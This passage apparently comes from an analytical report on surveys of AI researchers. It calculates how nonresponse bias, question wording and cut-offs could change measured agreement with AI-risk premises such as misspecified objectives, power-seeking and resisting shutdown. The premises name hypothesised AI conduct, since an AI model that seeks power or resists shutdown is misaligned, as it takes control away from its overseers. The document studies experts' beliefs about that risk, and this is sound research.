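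The most likely reason is that Gates put both claims in the same form. Both were about "highly intelligent systems", with no date, and both came with an explanation of how the harm would happen. ESPAI's two items differ from each other in all these respects, so the interviews support the suspicion that the items' wording causes much of the fall. The interviews can't settle the matter, because resisting shutdown is only part of seeking power, and some people may believe that a machine would protect its plans but doubt that it would try to take control. Field's survey can't settle it either, since none of its nine statements is about wrongly specified goals.

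Agreement dropped when Gates asked people whether they would work on the problem. Among those who had accepted the argument about wrong goals and answered this question, 68% said no. So did 69% of those who had rejected the argument, but that group had only about 13 people because Gates tended not to ask unconvinced interviewees. Those who said no explained that they had other interests and skills, that it was not their problem to address, or that they would first need to see examples in current systems. Most of these reasons are about their own careers, and a researcher can give them while believing that someone else should do the work.

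## How large the errors would have to be to change the pattern

Surveys and interviews include only people who agree to take part. The views of the rest are unknown, but one can calculate how different they would have to be to overturn a particular result.

### What nonrespondents would have to think

Let r be the share of invited researchers who responded, s the share of respondents who accept a claim, and u the share of nonrespondents who would accept it. The share among everyone invited is

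p = r × s + (1 − r) × u

and the error from nonresponse is

s − p = (1 − r) × (s − u)

In 2023, 15% responded and 54% of respondents called Russell's problem at least "very important". If only 30% of nonrespondents agreed, the true share would be

0.15 × 54% + 0.85 × 30% = 34%

and the survey would have overstated agreement by 20 points. A far smaller gap would be enough to remove the majority, since the true share falls below half if fewer than 49.3% of nonrespondents agree.

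The true share would be 8% if no nonrespondent agreed and 93% if all of them did. Apart from a small sampling error, it must lie within this range, however unusual the nonrespondents are. The economist Charles Manski has developed this kind of reasoning, called partial identification, since 1989. He starts with what the data imply without any assumption about the missing people, then adds assumptions and checks how much each one narrows the range.

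The worst-case range is also almost useless because it is so wide. At a 15% response rate, it spans 85 percentage points whatever the answers. Even if every respondent agreed, that would prove only that at least 15% of researchers do. To prove a majority without assumptions, a survey needs answers from more than half of the people it invites, and no ESPAI survey has come close. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The response rate was about 10%, somewhat higher than a rate based only on the analysed answers. The worst-case range for the 72% who wanted more safety research that year is 7% to 97%.

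### The selection ratio

A more useful calculation starts from how willing people were to respond. The selection ratio, k, is how many times as likely people who accept a claim are to take the survey as people who reject it. If those who reject it respond with probability q, those who accept it respond with probability kq. The share of respondents who accept the claim is then

s = kpq / (kpq + (1 − p)q) = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

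It is easier to see what selection does by using odds, the number of people who accept a claim for each person who rejects it:

s / (1 − s) = k × p / (1 − p)

Selection multiplies the odds by k, so dividing by k recovers the true odds. Solving for p gives the corrected share:

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

For the 54%, this gives the following results at an overall response rate of 15%.

| Selection ratio | True share | Response rate of those who agree | Response rate of those who disagree |
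|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 1.17 | 50% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 18.5% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 37% | 21.9% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 28% | 28.8% | 9.6% |

The majority disappears if people who take Russell's problem seriously respond at 16.2% and everyone else at 13.8%. A difference that small would be hard to rule out in any voluntary survey. The earlier example, in which 30% of nonrespondents agreed, requires people who take the problem seriously to respond at about 2.3 times the rate of everyone else.

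The largest known differences in response between demographic groups are around 1.5-fold. A difference of that size in either direction would put the true share between 44% and 64%. A threefold difference would mean that a reported 40% was really 18%, close to the 20% that a commenter on Grace's forum post estimated.

Other majorities in the 2023 survey differ greatly in how much selection they can withstand.

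| Result | Share of respondents | True share if k = 2 | Ratio at which the majority disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is important to some degree | 86% | 75% | 6.1 |
| Safety research deserves more priority | 70% | 54% | 2.3 |
| An extremely bad outcome has at least a 5% chance | 58% | 41% | 1.4 |
| Russell's problem is harder than others in AI | 57% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Russell's problem is at least "very important" | 54% | 37% | 1.17 |
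| The explosion argument has about an even chance or better | 53% | 36% | 1.13 |

The third row concerns the survey's best-known number, the median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Committed researchers are too few to have produced that median alone, but a mild tendency across the whole sample for worried people to respond more would be enough. If the response rate were 17.4% among people who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 12.6% among everyone else, the true median would be on the verge of falling below 5%.

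The formula also gives a limit on how far selection can distort an average probability. For a given average, the distortion is greatest when every answer is either 0% or 100%, which is equivalent to people accepting or rejecting a claim. If no respondent was more than twice as likely to take part as any other, the true mean on the general extinction question is at least 8.8%, compared with the reported 16.2%. At a ratio of three, it is at least 6.1%. The average probability of HLMI by 2047, reported as 50%, would be at least 33% at a ratio of two and at least 25% at a ratio of three. These limits are pessimistic, since most people gave answers between 0% and 100%.

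### Level and order

The order of the shares matters more than their level for finding which premise researchers doubt most, and selection is much less likely to change the order. Suppose more respondents accept premise A than premise B, so the odds of acceptance are higher for A. If both premises have the same selection ratio, correcting for selection divides both odds by that ratio, and A's odds stay higher. More researchers therefore accept A than B, whatever the ratio is.

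The same correction can change the size of a fall. With a common ratio of two, 86% and 50% become 75% and 33%, so a 36-point fall grows to 42 points. At the same ratio, a fall from 54% to 30% shrinks from 24 points to 19.

If the ratios differ, the order reverses only when

k_A / k_B > odds of A / odds of B

where both odds come from the respondents' answers. The share giving power-seeking an even chance or better is at most 50%, so take 30% as an illustration. The odds are 1.17 for Russell's problem at 54% and 0.43 for power-seeking at 30%, so the selection ratio for Russell's problem would have to be more than 2.7 times the ratio for power-seeking. This would happen if, for example, accepting Russell's problem made people 2.8 times as likely to respond and their view on power-seeking made no difference.

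The order of the two shares depends only on people who accept exactly one claim, because those who accept both or neither affect both shares equally. If the two answers were unrelated, 38% of respondents would accept only Russell's problem and 14% only power-seeking. To reverse the order, the first group would have to be 2.7 times as likely to respond as the second. The ratio needed is probably higher, because fewer people accept just one claim if the answers are positively linked. With a split of 30% and 6%, for example, it would be five.

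The argument also applies to changes over time. The share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, which multiplied the odds by 2.4. If selection was equally strong in both years, it cannot have caused the rise. For selection to account for the whole rise, the selection ratio would have had to grow by a factor of 2.4.

### When selection differs between premises

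The ratio is unlikely to be exactly the same for every premise. Even if a single trait, such as concern about AI risk, drives participation, it will be more closely linked to some premises than to others.

Researchers who work on AI safety are the obvious case, because they may accept power-seeking far more often than their colleagues do. Suppose they make up 4% of those invited but 10% of respondents, which is close to the 10.3% that AI Impacts uses as a rough upper limit for this group. Suppose also that 95% of them call Russell's problem very important and 90% expect power-seeking. If the totals among respondents are 54% and 30%, the other respondents must accept the two claims at 49% and 23%. Giving the safety researchers their correct weight produces

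Russell's problem: 0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 49.4% = 51%

Power-seeking: 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 23.3% = 26%

Here safety researchers are 2.7 times as likely to respond as everyone else, but the selection ratios for the two claims are only 1.1 and 1.2 because the group is so small. Correcting for their higher response rate slightly increases the fall in agreement between the two steps, from 24 to 25 points. If the worry about committed safety researchers is right, the survey overstates agreement with the power-seeking claim, and the correction would strengthen the finding that agreement falls at that step.

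For response bias to have reversed the pattern, the sample would have to over-represent people who accept Russell's point about objectives but doubt that systems will seek power. Such people surely exist; an engineer who regularly repairs badly specified objectives may still find the idea of a power-seeking machine silly. But it is hard to see why an invitation to a survey on "the future of AI progress" would attract them several times as strongly as colleagues with the opposite pair of views.

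Selection is more likely to affect a single premise in the case of acceleration, since an excess of AI enthusiasts could raise agreement with the explosion argument alone. The shares for that argument and Russell's problem are 53% and 54%, so almost any difference in the ratios would change the gap between them.

### Wording acts on one item

None of this protects the order against wording, which can move one answer and leave the others alone.

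Wording effects and selection bias can be compared by how much each changes the odds. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 41.2% gave extinction within 100 years at least a 10% chance, and 51.4% did so when the question named humans' inability to control AI. That change multiplied the odds by 1.5, as a selection ratio of 1.5 would if it affected only one item. The two questions describe different events, so this is only a rough guide to what wording alone can do. Acquiescence averaged ten points in Krosnick's review, and an effect of that size on the question about Russell's problem would also multiply the odds by about 1.5.

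If Russell's passage raised the odds of agreement by a factor of 1.5 and the word "power" lowered them on the other item by the same factor, together they would distort the comparison by a factor of 2.25. With shares of 54% and 30%, a further factor of about 1.2 from selection would be enough to reverse the order. If the true figure for power-seeking among respondents is close to 50%, one such wording effect could reverse the order without any selection.

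Choosing a cut-off can matter more than either. The odds of accepting Russell's problem are 6.1 if "moderately important" counts as acceptance and 1.17 if it doesn't. Classifying that one answer differently changes the odds by a factor of about five, and a better sample wouldn't settle how to classify it.

### Testing each fall

The table applies the reversal test to each step in the 2023 results. "Ratio needed" is how many times as large the selection ratio of the more accepted claim would have to be.

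| Comparison | Shares of respondents | Ratio needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI and the explosion argument | No share; 53% | None | Cannot be assessed |
| Explosion argument and Russell's problem as at least "very important" | 53%; 54% | 1.04 | No clear difference |
| Russell's problem as at least "very important" and power-seeking | 54%; at most 50% | At least 1.17 | Fragile |
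| Russell's problem as important to any degree and power-seeking | 86%; at most 50% | At least 6.1 | Robust to selection, but depends on the cut-off |
| Power-seeking and catastrophe | At most 50%; 58% or 38% | None | Cannot be assessed |
| Russell's problem as at least "very important" and as more valuable to work on | 54%; 31% | 2.6 | Robust to selection, fragile to wording |

The feasibility question doesn't produce a share to compare. But selection is unlikely to be hiding a general belief that human-level AI is impossible, because even at a ratio of three, the average chance given for it by 2047 would be at least 25%.

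Respondents' doubt about *rapid* acceleration is more robust than their split over the explosion argument. If the survey attracted too many people who expect fast progress, the median chance of 20% for a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI is too high, and researchers in general are more doubtful than the respondents. The survey could exaggerate the doubt only if it attracted too many people who expect slow progress, which is less likely.

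Whether survey error could explain the fall in agreement at the power-seeking premise depends on the cut-off. With the strict cut-off, a small error could close the gap, unless agreement with power-seeking is far below 50%. With the loose cut-off, the gap is too large for plausible selection or the measured wording effects to close, but this compares calling something a moderately important problem with giving an event at least an even chance. The size of the fall therefore cannot be assessed from the published figures.

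At the catastrophe step, the choice of cut-off can change the order even if the data contain no errors. Agreement rises or stays level after power-seeking if the cut-off is a 5% chance, and may fall if it is 10%.

At the priority step, the same people rated the importance of Russell's problem and the value of working on it. Few of them could have rated the work as more valuable without also rating the problem as very important, so selection is an especially poor explanation for the fall in agreement between the two questions. Wording is a good explanation, because agreement rises to 70% on the broader question about safety research.

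### Reweighting

Survey researchers commonly correct for uneven response by giving more weight to answers from groups that responded less. This changes a result by roughly the change in a group's share of the sample multiplied by the difference between its opinion and everyone else's. Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. If they made up 20% of nonrespondents, they would be about 12% of respondents and 19% of everyone contacted. If the share who called Russell's problem very important were 20 points lower among industry researchers than among other researchers, reweighting would lower the overall share of 54% by only 1.3 points.

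Grace and colleagues do not report weighted results, and nobody seems to have published a reweighted version of the premise items. The Pew Research Center (2025) left its own survey of AI experts unweighted because no definitive source describes the makeup of AI experts as a whole. That reason applies less to ESPAI, whose organisers have a list of everyone they invited and have already looked up the characteristics of 589 nonrespondents, which they could use as a benchmark.

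The likely gain is small, though, and reweighting assumes that industry researchers who answered think like those who did not.

### Going back to the people who did not answer

Researchers can test that assumption only by getting answers from some of the people who did not respond. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz described a method for this in 1946, in which researchers draw a random sample of nonrespondents, try much harder to reach them, and use their answers to represent everyone who did not respond the first time.

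In their earlier survey of AI experts, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from a list of the most cited AI authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. The three who did all expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, which gives no support to the suspicion that sceptics had stayed away. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research, had refused outright, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". People like him are the least likely to give in to a second request, and 25 of the 28 still did not answer.

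A follow-up to ESPAI could be short, with only the questions on Russell's problem and power-seeking. Suppose 600 randomly chosen nonrespondents received it, 300 answered, and 45% of those called Russell's problem very important. The combined estimate would be

0.15 × 54% + 0.85 × 45% = 46%

with a margin of error of about five points, if the 300 are typical of nonrespondents. Without that assumption, the worst-case range would still shrink from 85 points to about 43, before sampling error. Because the same 300 people would answer both questions, the follow-up would also show whether the order of the two steps holds among people who ignored the original survey.

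Getting half of them to answer would be difficult, and money may not be enough. In the discussion of Grace's post, the commenter lilly suggested inviting about 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100. Even with a 30% response rate, this would cost $120,000, which is less than $50 for every 2023 respondent (roughly $139,000). The reply was that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. A trial that randomly assigned nonrespondents to different payments and questionnaire lengths could settle whether paying more helps before anyone paid for a full follow-up.
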